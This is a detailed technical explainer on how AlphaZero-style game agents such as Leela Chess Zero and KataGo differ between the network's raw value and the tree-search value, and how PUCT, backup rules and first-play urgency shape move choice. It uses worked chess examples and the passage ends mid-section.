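# Raw network values and search values in AlphaZero-style game agents

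## The two values an AlphaZero-style agent gives a position

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules and no human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) that it overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training. It then played a 100-game match against Stockfish without losing. AlphaZero generalised an earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go. The open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela) follows the same design.

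An AlphaZero-style agent gives a position two values, which can differ a little or a lot. The first is a neural network's estimate, made in one step, of how the game will end. The second comes from a tree search, which applies the same network to many positions that could arise later in the game and averages the resulting estimates. People who discuss the agent's "evaluation" often mean one of these values without saying which.

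### What the network outputs

The network takes as input the position s, encoded as a stack of grids that mark where each kind of piece stands, together with the last few positions and details such as castling rights. It computes two outputs at once, written as (p, v) = f(s) in the AlphaZero paper.

The first output, the policy, is a list of probabilities, one for each move. AlphaZero's chess network has 4,672 slots for moves, most of them illegal in any given position, so the program sets the illegal ones to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. The probability the policy gives move a in position s, before any search, is the prior, P(s,a). *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) describes the prior as a "first glance" weighting of candidate moves that sets the order in which the search considers them.

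The second output is the raw value, v(s), which the network computes from s in one evaluation without search. It estimates the expected value of the final result z, scored −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win, so it runs from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). AlphaGo Zero's value amounted to a probability of winning, since its games had only two possible results. In chess, where draws are common, a raw value of +0.2 means an expected score of 60 per cent, but the chance of winning may be much smaller.

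A single number cannot distinguish a dead draw from a wild position that one side will win, with equal chances for each, because both come out at 0. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) compares two drawn games from a computer championship. In one, the engine's estimate of the chance of a draw stayed below one half until move 50. In the other, a draw was the expected result from early on. Leela's networks since July 2019 therefore output three probabilities, for a win, a draw and a loss. The search still needs one number, and the simplest conversion, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, is to subtract the probability of a loss from the probability of a win. A sample line of Leela's output lists 395, 324 and 281 parts per thousand for win, draw and loss, which gives 0.395 − 0.281 = +0.114.

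The network always receives the board from the perspective of the player about to move, and its value describes that player's prospects. After White moves, it is Black's turn, so an output of −0.06 for the new position means +0.06 for White. After Black replies, the output is from White's perspective again. Unless stated otherwise, every value below is from the perspective of the player to move at the root, the position in which the agent must choose a move. The positions one move later are called child positions, and their raw values are shown with the sign already changed.

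The network learns both outputs from self-play. The program starts with random network weights and plays both sides of many games, choosing every move by search. Training pulls the policy output towards the share of visits that the search gave each move. This target is available for every position as soon as its search ends. Training also pulls the value output v towards the result of the game z by penalising the squared error (z − v)². *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) points out that this second target is available only once the game is over.

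*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) defines the raw value as the expected outcome under AlphaZero's current policy, and in self-play that policy includes search. So the network predicts how a game between two searching players will end, not the result under perfect play, and it makes this prediction without searching.

### One pass of the search

The search, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree whose nodes are positions and whose branches are moves. A simulation is one pass from the root to a new position and back. For each move a in a position s, the tree stores the prior P(s,a), a visit count N(s,a) (the number of simulations that have gone through the move) and an action value Q(s,a) (the current average value for the move). *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues,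 describes the steps of a simulation, which AlphaZero and Leela keep with small changes.

- **Select.** Starting at the root, the program follows moves already in the tree. At each position it picks the move with the best mix of a high action value, a high prior and a low visit count, by a rule known as PUCT.
- **Expand.** Sooner or later the path reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The program adds it to the tree with its legal moves, all at zero visits.
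- **Evaluate.** The network processes the new position once. The policy output supplies the priors for its moves, and the value output supplies its raw value. If the game has ended there, the program uses the actual result instead.
- **Back up.** That one value travels back along the path to the root. Every move on the path gains a visit, and its action value shifts to take in the new number, with the sign changed for the moves of the other player.

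Suppose White is to move at the root, and a simulation runs through the king's pawn opening e4 and the reply e5, both already in the tree, to the new position after the knight move Nf3. Black is to move there, and the network outputs −0.04. The search passes this value back up the tree, recording +0.04 for Nf3 and e4, because they are White's moves, and −0.04 for Black's move e5. Nothing else in the tree changes, and the next simulation uses the slightly different averages.

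The word "simulation" can mislead because in older Monte Carlo programs it meant playing a line out to the end of the game with fast, crude moves and scoring the result. AlphaGo Zero and its successors have no such playouts, so a simulation that does not reach the end of the game adds only one more raw value, taken from a position deeper in the tree.

The amount of search varies widely. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in its training games. In its match against Stockfish, it searched about 80,000 positions a second and had a minute for each move, so it could search nearly five million positions before moving. When the search stops, the agent in match play chooses the root move with the most visits. At least in AlphaGo Zero, it then keeps the part of the tree below that move, so a later search often begins with averages from an earlier one.

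AlphaZero plays much worse without search. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) puts the loss at about 1,000 Elo points when the agent chooses moves from its policy output alone. For scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. The 1,000-point figure concerns the policy and doesn't measure how accurate the raw value is.

### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

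By the end of a search, there are at least four kinds of value, and any of them might be taken as the agent's evaluation of the position.

A position's raw value is the network's output for that position. The network evaluates the root, which is the position on the board, separately from its children, which are the positions after each legal move. The best raw value among the children therefore need not equal the root's, although the two would be equal if the network were perfectly consistent.

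The action values after search are the averages Q(s,a) for the moves at the root. A move's action value starts as the raw value of the position it leads to, because the first simulation through the move stops there. Later simulations go deeper and add the raw values of later positions to the average. A move's action value is therefore, in effect, the search value of the position it leads to.

The search value of the root is the estimate for the current position after the search. It is an average over the simulations, so the most-visited moves influence it most, but the weaker moves that the search tried also affect it.

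An old printout shows most of these side by side. The technical wiki of Leela Chess Zero, in a version from May 2019, reproduces the engine's statistics for all 20 possible first moves in chess after a short search, with 831 visits shared among them. Seven of the moves give the picture:

| First move | Prior | Visits | Raw value of child position | Action value after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
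| e4 | 10.0% | 128 | +0.056 | +0.058 |
| c4 | 6.6% | 84 | +0.054 | +0.042 |
| d4 | 7.9% | 81 | +0.047 | +0.041 |
| e3 | 5.7% | 48 | +0.023 | +0.015 |
| Nc3 | 5.7% | 44 | +0.018 | +0.023 |
| h3 | 4.7% | 34 | −0.002 | +0.002 |
| g4 | 2.8% | 11 | −0.065 | −0.088 |

The two right-hand columns are close. The widest gap among all 20 moves is about 0.023 on a scale two units long, for the weak advance g4. But every training game began from this position, and the search was small, so the printout is a poor guide to how large the gap can get in other positions.

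The average value of the root can differ from the value of the move the agent chooses. In the same Leela search, weighting the 20 action values by their visits gives about +0.017 for the root, while e4, the move Leela would play, has a value of +0.058. The statement "the search gave White +0.06" would therefore be correct for e4 but not for the position's average. AlphaGo Zero uses both kinds of value when deciding whether to resign, and it resigns only when its root value and its best child value are both below a threshold.

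Chess software usually converts the search value into pawns before displaying it. Under Leela's 2019 formula, for example, an average search value of +0.2 appears as an advantage of 0.36 pawns. The number on the screen is therefore a search value in other units, and the network's raw value for the position may be different.

### Level disagreement and ranking disagreement

The raw value and the search value can disagree in two ways. In a level disagreement, the two values of the same position differ in size or sign. In a ranking disagreement, the move that leads to the child position with the best raw value is not the move with the most search visits.

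Take two invented positions, each with only two legal moves, A and B, and 100 simulations.

| | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| Raw value of the root | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Raw value of the child after A | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Raw value of the child after B | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Visits to A and B | 80 and 20 | 20 and 80 |
| Action value of A after search | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Action value of B after search | −0.30 | +0.35 |
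| Search value of the root | −0.14 | +0.30 |

In the first position, the opponent has a strong attack that appears only a few moves deeper and works against both A and B. Search therefore lowers the root estimate from +0.30, a comfortable advantage, to −0.14, a slight disadvantage. A still remains the preferred move, as it leads to the better child position before the search and keeps its lead over B afterward.

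In the second position, the search finds a tactical problem with A and finds that B is somewhat better than it looked, so it switches to B. The root's value stays at +0.30 because the loss on A and the gain on B cancel in the average. Comparing only the root's two values would therefore miss the change of move. The child positions do show level disagreements (A's value drops by 0.25), so the result of a comparison depends on which position is compared.

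Leela's printout contains milder cases. The moves e3 and Nc3 swap places between the two columns, but e4 ranks first in both, so this is not a ranking disagreement in the sense used here. The value of h3 changes sign, from just below zero to just above it, but the shift is only 0.004. Counting sign changes without regard to their size would give this shift the same weight as the collapse in the first invented position.

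A third mismatch can arise between the network's own two outputs. The policy output may favour one move while the value output, applied to the child positions, favours another. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) is about agreement between these two outputs. They could agree perfectly and still differ from the search if both missed a tactic that the search found.

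These distinctions matter most when people try to explain a move. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts inside the network and tested how well those concepts predict its value output. They explicitly limited their study to the network's value and candidate moves, the "intuitive" side of play, and excluded the search's calculations. Explanations of single moves are often less careful. Someone who says that the agent played A in the first position above "because it judged the position as favourable" is right if the judgment is the raw value of +0.30, but wrong if it is the search value of −0.14 or A's action value of −0.10. Such an explanation is ambiguous unless the speaker specifies which value they mean.

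## How tree search combines many raw values into one

AlphaZero combines many raw values into one search value by averaging them for each move. Zahavy and colleagues list four numbers stored for each move: the prior, the visit count N(s,a), the total W(s,a) of the values that simulations have passed back through the move, and the action value Q(s,a), which is W divided by N. N, W and Q start at zero, but these initial zeros are not counted as values in the average.

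Suppose a simulation ends at a position with value v. For each move on the path to that position, the search then makes these updates:

- N(s,a) ← N(s,a) + 1
- W(s,a) ← W(s,a) + v
- Q(s,a) ← W(s,a) / N(s,a)

Here v takes the perspective of the player who made the move. The master's thesis *General Tree Evaluation for AlphaZero* (Jaldevik, 2024) uses an equivalent form that doesn't need the total: the new Q is the old Q plus (v − old Q) / N. This form shows how little one simulation can change Q late in a search. The hundredth value to pass through a move shifts Q one hundredth of the way from the old average to that value.

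### Every evaluation counts once

The root also has a value that belongs to none of its moves, namely its own raw value v(s). The search value counts this as one visit and adds the visits to all the moves:

search value = (v(s) + Σ N(a)Q(a)) / (1 + Σ N(a))

The sums run over the legal moves at the root, and N(a) and Q(a) are short for N(s,a) and Q(s,a). The same formula holds at every other position in the tree that the network has evaluated.

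A search value is a weighted average in which moves with more visits count for more, and it is also a plain average of individual raw values. Suppose the root has 100 visits, the position after one of its moves has 40, and the position after a reply to that move has 10. The raw value of this last position makes up 1/10 of its own average, which makes up 10/40 of the average above it, which makes up 40/100 of the root's. Its share of the root's average is therefore 1/10 × 10/40 × 40/100 = 1/100. Jaldevik proves that the visit counts cancel in this way at any depth, so a raw value from eight moves ahead has the same weight as the root's own, even if the position can only be reached through a blunder.

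Finished games are the only positions that don't contribute a raw network value to the average. Leela scores checkmates, stalemates and draws by rule exactly, without the network (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025). A finished game has no further moves to add to the tree, so each simulation that returns to it adds the same exact result. To get the search value, the raw values of all evaluated positions and these exact results are added together, and the total is divided by the number of visits. Exact results usually play no part in the opening, but they can outweigh the raw values in an endgame.

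The search never removes a value from the average while it runs. If the network gives a position a high value and the search then finds a decisive reply for the opponent, the high value stays in the average, and only lower values found later can reduce its effect.

### How far the average can move from the raw value

Write n for the total number of visits to the root's moves, and Q̄ for the average of their action values weighted by visits. Subtracting v(s) from both sides of the formula gives the gap:

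search value − v(s) = n / (n + 1) × (Q̄ − v(s))

The fraction is 0.5 after one simulation below the root and 0.99 after 99, so the number of simulations soon has little direct effect on the gap. The gap is then almost exactly the average difference between the values found below the root and the root's own value. It is large when most of those differences have the same sign. If half the later positions have values 0.4 above the root's and half have values 0.4 below, the gap is zero, even though every one of those values differs from the root's.

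A real position shows how large it can become. Sandmann and colleagues, who study the network inside Leela, print its raw output for a chess puzzle with the label DsaGi. Black, to move, can give up a rook by capturing on g4 with check, and wins back more than the rook. The conventional engine Stockfish, searching to depth 20, puts Black almost six pawns ahead before the move. The network's output, from Black's perspective, is very different at the root and after the sacrifice:

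| Position | Win | Draw | Loss | Raw value | Prior of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 4.5% | 23.1% | 72.4% | −0.679 | |
| After the rook takes on g4 | 97.9% | 1.9% | 0.2% | +0.977 | 12.1% |
| After the rook moves to f1 | 0.8% | 25.6% | 73.6% | −0.728 | 40.4% |
| After the rook moves to h1 | 0.9% | 35.8% | 63.3% | −0.624 | 23.0% |

The network rates Black's position as close to lost at the root, but as almost certainly won one move later, with the rook on g4.

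After the search visits each of these three moves once, the root has four values to average: (−0.679 + 0.977 − 0.728 − 0.624) / 4, which is about −0.26. The sacrifice has already raised the estimate by 0.4, but Black still appears to be losing. Two more values of +0.977 from the sacrifice's branch raise the average to +0.15, and a total of ten from that branch raises it to about +0.60. If 97 of the first 100 evaluations come from that branch and average +0.977, the root's average reaches about +0.93.

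The last three figures assume, for simplicity, that every later position below the sacrifice has the same value as the first. A real search would evaluate many positions there, including some after poor replies by White and some after Black fails to follow up, and their average could be higher or lower. The direction of the change doesn't depend on this assumption. With 97 per cent of the evaluations under the sacrifice, the root would be positive as long as those evaluations averaged more than about +0.02.

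So the raw value and the search value of this position differ by about 1.6 on a scale two units long. To see where the gap comes from, it helps to split Q̄ − v(s) into parts. Let w(a) be move a's share of the visits and v(a) the raw value of the position after it. Then

Q̄ − v(s) = [Σ P(a)v(a) − v(s)] + Σ [w(a) − P(a)] v(a) + Σ w(a) [Q(a) − v(a)]

The bracket at the start compares the root's raw value with the prior-weighted average of its children's raw values, to measure how consistent the network's values are from one move to the next. The middle sum measures how far the search has shifted its visits away from the priors. The last sum adds up how far deeper search has moved the action values from the raw values they started with.

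For DsaGi, the raw values after all 23 legal moves, weighted by their priors, average about −0.55, only 0.13 above the root's −0.68. The root's low value therefore fits the network's move preferences fairly well, since these put almost two thirds of the probability on the two rook retreats. In the example with 100 evaluations, the simplification sets the last sum to zero, so the remaining 1.49 comes entirely from the middle sum. That sum is large because 98 per cent of the visits below the root go to a move with a prior of 12 per cent.

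If the search had spread its visits exactly as the priors suggest, this root's value would have stayed near −0.55 however long it ran, unless deeper positions changed the estimate. More evaluations aren't enough to correct the value unless the search directs them to the right move, which the PUCT rule is designed to do.

### What averaging does badly

An average changes slowly when the search finds a refutation, meaning a reply that shows a move to be bad. Suppose a move has 100 visits and an action value of +0.30 when the search finds a reply worth −0.80 to the player who made the move, and every later simulation through the move follows that reply. After 20 of these simulations, the action value is still +0.12. It falls below zero after 38 and reaches −0.70 after 1,000.

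The delay grows with depth. If a refutation lies three levels further down and gets half of the visits at each level, its value makes up only one eighth of the average at the top. The search must first shift visits to the refuting line at the lowest level, then at the next, before the refutation has much effect on the averages higher up.

This does more harm to the displayed value than to the choice of move. Once the refuted move's action value falls below a rival's, the search starts to visit the rival more and makes few further visits to the refuted move. The refuted move's action value may then stay at, say, +0.05, although the move loses. That can be accurate enough to reject the move, but it is a badly wrong estimate of how good the move is.

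Averaging also includes the values of bad moves. Suppose a move allows two replies, a refutation worth −0.80 to the root player and a blunder worth +0.90, and the search gives them 80 and 20 visits. The average is −0.46, but the move is worth −0.80 because a competent opponent would choose the refutation. Averaging therefore overestimates the root player's value at the opponent's turns, and it underestimates that value at the root player's own turns, where it includes the player's bad options. Jaldevik describes the average as an underestimate of the best achievable value. That holds where one agent makes all the decisions, but in a two-player game the two errors have opposite signs, so the average can be too high or too low.

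Both faults shrink as the search grows if the selection rule gives the best move at each position a growing share of the visits. Jaldevik sketches an argument that, under PUCT, the bonus for little-visited moves fades in the limit, visits concentrate on the move with the highest action value, and the average approaches the value of best play. Because this argument concerns the limit, it gives little information about a search as short as AlphaZero's 800 simulations per training move.

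### Taking the maximum instead

An alternative is to give each position the value of its best move alone, where "best" on the opponent's turns means best for the opponent. This is the minimax rule. Conventional chess programs rely on it, including Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997. In the DsaGi example, minimax would set the root's value to +0.977 as soon as the search had visited the sacrifice once, and a refutation would change it just as quickly.

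The drawback of using the maximum is that the root's value comes from a single position, the one at the end of the best line found so far. Any error the network makes there passes directly to the root. If the +0.977 after the sacrifice had been a mistake, taking the maximum would still have given the root that value immediately, whereas averaging would have given it −0.26 until the search gathered more evidence.

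Taking the maximum of several raw values gives an overestimate on average, because overestimated moves are more likely to have the highest value. If 20 moves all lead to positions with a true value of 0, and each raw value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest raw value will be +0.19 on average. With two moves it would be +0.06, so the bias grows with the number of moves. The opponent's turns produce a bias in the opposite direction, which may cancel some of it.

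The average is much less affected by errors of this kind. Jaldevik proves that weighting moves by their visits gives the lowest variance of any weighting if the game involves no chance and the errors of the raw values are independent and have equal variance. The variance is then σ²/N, where σ is the standard deviation of one raw value's error and N is the number of evaluations. With σ = 0.30 and 100 evaluations, the error of the average would have a standard deviation of 0.03.

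However, the errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because all the raw values in a tree come from one network and positions a few moves apart look much alike. Misjudging a pawn structure or an exposed king can therefore distort hundreds of evaluations in the same way. Jaldevik notes that the network gives the same output whenever it sees the same position, so two branches leading to that position share their error completely. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.25, the standard deviation in the example is 0.15 instead of 0.03, and further search cannot reduce it below 0.15.

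### Rules between the two

Several researchers have looked for a compromise between the average and the maximum. According to Jaldevik's survey, Rémi Coulom argued that the average underestimates the best move and the maximum is too sensitive to noise. Marc Lanctot and colleagues proposed a weighted mixture of the two. Tuan Dam and colleagues proposed a power mean, which raises the values to a power p before averaging them and then takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the maximum.

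Jaldevik's own rule starts from the weights that give the lowest variance, which under the assumptions above are the visit counts. It multiplies each weight by exp(βQ), where Q is the move's action value, so that moves with higher values count for more, and then rescales the weights to add up to one. β sets how strongly the rule favours those moves. The result is close to the average when β is near zero and close to the maximum when β is very large. The rule treats the position's own raw value as one more move with a single visit.

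Applied to DsaGi, with the same simplification as before and settings chosen only for illustration, the rules give the root these values:

| Rule | After 4 evaluations | After 100 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.26 | +0.93 |
| Half average, half maximum | +0.36 | +0.95 |
| Jaldevik's rule, β = 1 | +0.37 | +0.97 |
| Power mean, p = 4 (values rescaled to run from 0 to 1) | +0.40 | +0.96 |
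| Maximum | +0.98 | +0.98 |

The choice of rule matters a lot after four evaluations but hardly at all after 100, because by then almost all the visits have gone to one move. The rules would give different values for longer in a position where visits were split among several moves.

### What tests of these rules found

Jaldevik reports that Thomas Keller and Malte Helmert improved performance by replacing the average with two greedier rules. Jaldevik's own experiments compare a standard AlphaZero agent with two variants. The first variant builds its tree in the standard way and uses the mixed rule only to choose its final move. The second also uses the mixed rule inside the tree, in place of the average Q, which directly tests a change of backup.

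The test problems were small grid worlds with a single agent. In Cliff Walking, the agent must cross a grid of 6 by 12 squares along the edge of a cliff. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route takes 13 steps. Jaldevik trained each agent ten times with each of four search budgets, from 16 to 128 simulations per move. The agent that used the mixed rule inside the tree learned the shortest route every time. The standard agent often failed to reach the goal at the smaller budgets, and when it succeeded, it tended to detour away from the cliff.

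Results were less consistent on Frozen Lake, a grid with holes to avoid. On the 4-by-4 map with 64 simulations, both agents with the mixed rule reached the goal in all ten final runs, and the standard agent reached it in four. With 32 simulations, the standard agent never reached the goal. The agent that used the mixed rule only for its final choice succeeded seven times, but the one that also used it inside the tree succeeded twice. On the larger map, the agent that used the rule in both places did best overall, but it performed somewhat worse with 128 simulations than with 64. Jaldevik suspects better tuning would fix this.

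In a Cliff Walking experiment, Jaldevik removed the network and gave the agents each square's exact distance to the goal as its value, so every evaluation in the tree was correct. Each simulation budget was run 100 times. Adding up the thesis's average visit counts for the squares shows that the standard agent needed about 20 steps with 16 simulations and about 32 with 128, so more search made it worse. The agent with the mixed rule inside the tree needed about 16 steps at either budget. Since the evaluations were exact, the standard agent's detours must have come from the way the search combined them with the costs along each path. Its simulations sometimes stepped off the cliff, and the averages for nearby squares then included falls that the agent would never choose to take.

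Jaldevik also tested whether the standard agent only needed a different amount of exploration. Varying the exploration constant from 0.01 to 100 changed the agent's routes, but no setting made them as short as those of the agents with the mixed rule.

These results apply only partly to chess and Go. A fall in Cliff Walking carries the same penalty as 100 steps, so one fall in 100 simulations shifts the average by a whole step, which is enough to make a longer path look better. Chess and Go score the result between −1 and +1, so a single disastrous line in 100 can shift the average by at most 0.02. The grid worlds also have no opponent whose bad replies would push the average the other way. The tests show that averaging can mislead a search even when every value it averages is correct, and that a mixed rule can help when simulations are few. They do not show how much a strong board-game program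 would gain from such a rule. AlphaZero and Leela keep the plain average, while KataGo, an open-source Go program, averages with altered weights.

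## Which numbers decide the move

An AlphaZero-style agent chooses its move by the visit counts at the root, not directly by any value. Values matter because they steer the visits. At each position on its way down the tree, a simulation follows the move with the highest PUCT score:

score(a) = Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

The sum over all legal moves b counts the simulations that have already gone through the position's moves. The exploration constant c sets the weight of the bonus. It is 1.1 in KataGo (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). Leela's default in match play is 1.745, and the engine raises it slightly as visits accumulate.

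Before a move has any visits, its prior dominates its score. Each visit then shrinks the bonus, so the action value matters more. Wu points out that if every move had the same action value, the visits would end up roughly proportional to the priors. A move with a low prior therefore needs a better action value to get as many visits as a move with a high prior, and the difference needed shrinks as the search grows. Suppose two moves with priors of 60 and 10 per cent receive all the visits between them, and c is 1.745. For the second move to get as many visits as the first, its action value must be higher by about 0.19 after 80 simulations, 0.06 after 800 and 0.02 after 8,000.

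### From visit counts to a move

In a match, the agent plays the root move with the most visits, so Leela stops searching early once no other move can overtake the leader.

Self-play games need variety, so early in the game the agent draws its move at random, with probabilities proportional to N(s,a)^(1/τ). The temperature τ controls how random the draw is. If two moves have 80 and 20 visits, the agent plays the first with probability 80 per cent at τ = 1 and 94 per cent at τ = 0.5. As τ approaches zero, the agent almost always plays the most-visited move, as it does in matches. Sandmann and colleagues report that Leela lowers the temperature over the first moves of each training game. An opening move from a self-play game may therefore be one that the search rated well below its best.

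Choosing the most-visited move protects the agent from errors in single evaluations. After one visit, a move's action value is the raw value of one child position, and a large error there could give a bad move the highest action value. A move collects many visits only if its average stays good as new evaluations come in. The most-visited move usually has the highest action value, but rankings by visits and by action value can differ. In the Leela printout of opening moves, e3 and Nc3 had equal priors, and e3 had more visits (48 against 44) despite its lower action value (+0.015 against +0.023).

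Leela's network has a third output, which predicts how many moves remain in the game. Leela can also use this prediction to add a small term to the PUCT score that favors shorter wins.

### What the root's raw value can still affect

The root's raw value v(s) does not appear in the PUCT score. Adding it would not change which move scores highest, because every move at the root would receive the same amount. In the chess puzzle DsaGi, the root's raw value is −0.679, which means the network evaluates Black's position as nearly lost. This value can't be used to choose between capturing on g4 and retreating the rook.

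The root's raw value counts once in the root's average, so it can still indirectly affect whether the agent resigns. After 800 simulations its weight in that average is only 1/801, but a program that resigned on the raw value alone, with a threshold of −0.6, would give up DsaGi in a winning position.

Another effect comes from first-play urgency, the value used in place of Q when a move has no visits. Sources disagree about whether AlphaZero treats such a move as a draw or a loss. Leela Chess Zero's primer gives the value as 0, meaning a draw. The blog post *What the FPU?* gives the same interpretation, based on AlphaZero's published pseudocode, which returns 0 for a move without visits. But *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaZero's values as running from 0 to 1, which makes 0 a loss. Three of that paper's four authors also worked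 on AlphaZero, so its account is probably right.

The difference matters most in bad positions. *What the FPU?* describes a program for five-in-a-row, a game that favours the first player. The program gave untried moves the value of a draw. When the second player was to move, the tried moves had negative averages, so almost any untried move looked better. Hundreds of moves received about one visit each, and the post estimates that this wasted over 200 of the 400 to 800 simulations available. In a good position, the same setting keeps the search on moves it has already tried.

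Leela and KataGo tie the stand-in to the position instead:

starting value = parent's average − r × √(sum of the priors of the moves already tried)

The parent's average is the current search value of the position where the move is available. Wu gives this formula for KataGo, with r = 0.2, and credits it to the older Go program Leela Zero, which uses r = 0.33 in match play. The reduction is applied because the remaining moves, which have lower priors, are expected to be worse than the ones already tried.

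The root's raw value is part of the parent's average, so it raises or lowers the starting value of all untried moves equally. This changes how soon the search tries a new move. It does not affect which untried move comes next, because these moves have the same starting value and differ only in their priors.

The root's raw value can serve as a guess for the value of a move that hasn't been searched. *What the FPU?* fitted a linear model to about 100,000 self-play positions of five-in-a-row and found Q(s,a) ≈ 0.7 v(s) + 0.4 P(s,a) − 0.2. The root's raw value therefore predicts the action values, but they tend to be less extreme. The coefficients come from one network and one game, and there is no reason to expect the same ones in chess.

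### The order of visits in DsaGi

The raw values of the children affect the choice of move much more, because each one is the first action value of the move leading to that child. The prior largely determines when the search first evaluates a child, and the search never evaluates many of them.

In DsaGi, the policy gives higher priors to the rook moves to f1 and h1 (40.4 and 23.0 per cent) than to the winning sacrifice on g4 (12.1 per cent), but the sacrifice has a much higher child raw value (+0.977, against −0.728 and −0.624 for the rook moves). The search has to try the two poor moves before it evaluates the good one.

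We can work out the order of visits by hand if we assume that the priors are the network's output without noise, c stays at 1.745, simulations run one at a time, and every later visit to a move returns the same value as the first. We also assume that the root's evaluation does not count as a simulation, and that the square root in the PUCT score is set to 1 for the first simulation, when the sum is still zero.

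If untried moves start at 0, the first simulation goes to f1 and the second to h1. The scores are then −0.23 for f1, −0.34 for h1 and +0.30 for the sacrifice, which gets the third simulation.

With Leela's rule, the root's low average makes the untried moves look bad, and the search keeps returning to the two rook moves:

| Simulation | Score of f1 | Score of h1 | Score of the sacrifice | Move visited |
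|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.027 | −0.278 | −0.467 | f1 |
| 2 | −0.375 | −0.512 | −0.701 | f1 |
| 3 | −0.395 | −0.354 | −0.622 | h1 |
| 4 | −0.321 | −0.276 | −0.586 | h1 |
| 5 | −0.258 | −0.356 | −0.516 | f1 |
| 6 | −0.334 | −0.325 | −0.474 | h1 |
| 7 | −0.296 | −0.378 | −0.420 | f1 |
| 8 | −0.355 | −0.359 | −0.385 | f1 |
| 9 | −0.395 | −0.340 | −0.352 | h1 |
| 10 | −0.375 | −0.383 | −0.309 | Sacrifice |

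The search first visits the sacrifice at the tenth simulation. The sacrifice then has by far the highest action value at the root, +0.977, but only one visit against five for f1, so an agent that stopped here would play f1. The sacrifice takes the lead in visits after 15 simulations, and it receives every simulation from the tenth to the 34th. By then the search has tried three of Black's 23 legal moves. It has not evaluated the positions after the other 20, so their raw values have not influenced the choice.

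The exact count is sensitive to details. Leela Chess Zero's primer puts the visits to the parent position under the square root, which adds one for the root's own evaluation. That convention brings the first visit forward to the ninth simulation. Changing other assumptions one at a time, with the original square root, gives these results:

| Assumption | First visit to the sacrifice | Simulations until it leads in visits |
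|---|---|---|
| Untried moves start at 0 (a draw) | 3rd | 4 |
| Untried moves start at −1 (a loss) | 10th | 15 |
| Leela's rule, as in the table above | 10th | 15 |
| Leela's rule, root raw value of 0 instead of −0.679 | 8th | 12 |
| Leela's rule, with the engine's flattened priors | 7th | 10 |

The last row is closer to how Leela plays, because by default the engine flattens the policy output with a temperature of 1.359 before it searches. This lowers the priors of the two rook moves to about 30 and 20 per cent and leaves the sacrifice at 12 per cent. In the row above it, changing the root's raw value from "nearly lost" to "level" brings the sacrifice forward by just two simulations, so that value has little influence.

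In a real search, deeper evaluations would shift the averages. Leela also selects several positions at once to use its hardware efficiently, so it makes some choices before it has the results of earlier ones. The search would probably still try the sacrifice before long, because that move's bonus grows until it is tried.

### Changing the priors while keeping the values

Sandmann and colleagues isolated the effect of the prior in an experiment. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles like DsaGi, in which the correct move ranks first at some intermediate layer of the network but not in the final policy output. They then built a second version of the engine that takes its priors from the network's second-to-last layer but keeps the original value output. In DsaGi, this change raises the sacrifice's prior from 12 to 61 per cent, so the search would try it first.

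The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles on which each version played the correct first move. With a budget of one node, the engine plays the policy's top move.

| Search budget in nodes | Normal priors | Priors from the second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

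The prior has a large effect on small searches and very little on large ones. The selection of puzzles favours the altered version because it includes only puzzles that the normal policy fails. On 23,601 puzzles that the normal policy solves, the altered version found the correct move in 76.7 per cent with one node and 98.6 per cent with eight. In both sets, a modest search corrects most of the errors caused by poor priors, provided that the network evaluates the position after the correct move well.

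During training, KataGo adds random noise to the root priors so that the search tries unusual moves, but Wu observed in informal tests that a good move found this way could get a poor first evaluation and no further visits. KataGo's training searches therefore give at least √(2 × P × total visits) visits to each root move that has been tried, where P is the move's prior. With a prior of 2 per cent and 600 visits in total, the minimum is about five.

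### Choosing by a cautious estimate of value

Visit counts respond slowly when a move's estimated value rises late in the search, as in the ten-simulation version of DsaGi. In match play, KataGo can choose by a lower confidence bound instead. It subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error from the action value of each move with enough visits, and plays the move with the highest result.

Suppose a single evaluation has a standard deviation of 0.30, and the program subtracts three standard errors from each move's action value to get a lower bound. Move A has 500 visits and an action value of +0.10, so its bound is +0.06. Move B has 300 visits and a value of +0.16, so its bound is +0.11. Move C has five visits and a value of +0.40, so its bound is about zero. The program plays B, although A has more visits and C has a higher action value. This rule uses the search values directly, and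 visit counts affect the choice through the size of the standard error.

### Gumbel agents and completed Q-values

Danihelka and colleagues redesigned how the move is chosen when the search runs few simulations, because trying only the moves with the highest priors can do worse than picking a move at random from the priors. For example, if three moves are worth 0, 0 and 1 and have priors of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, a search that tries only the first two finds nothing better than 0, while picking at random from the priors earns 0.2 on average.

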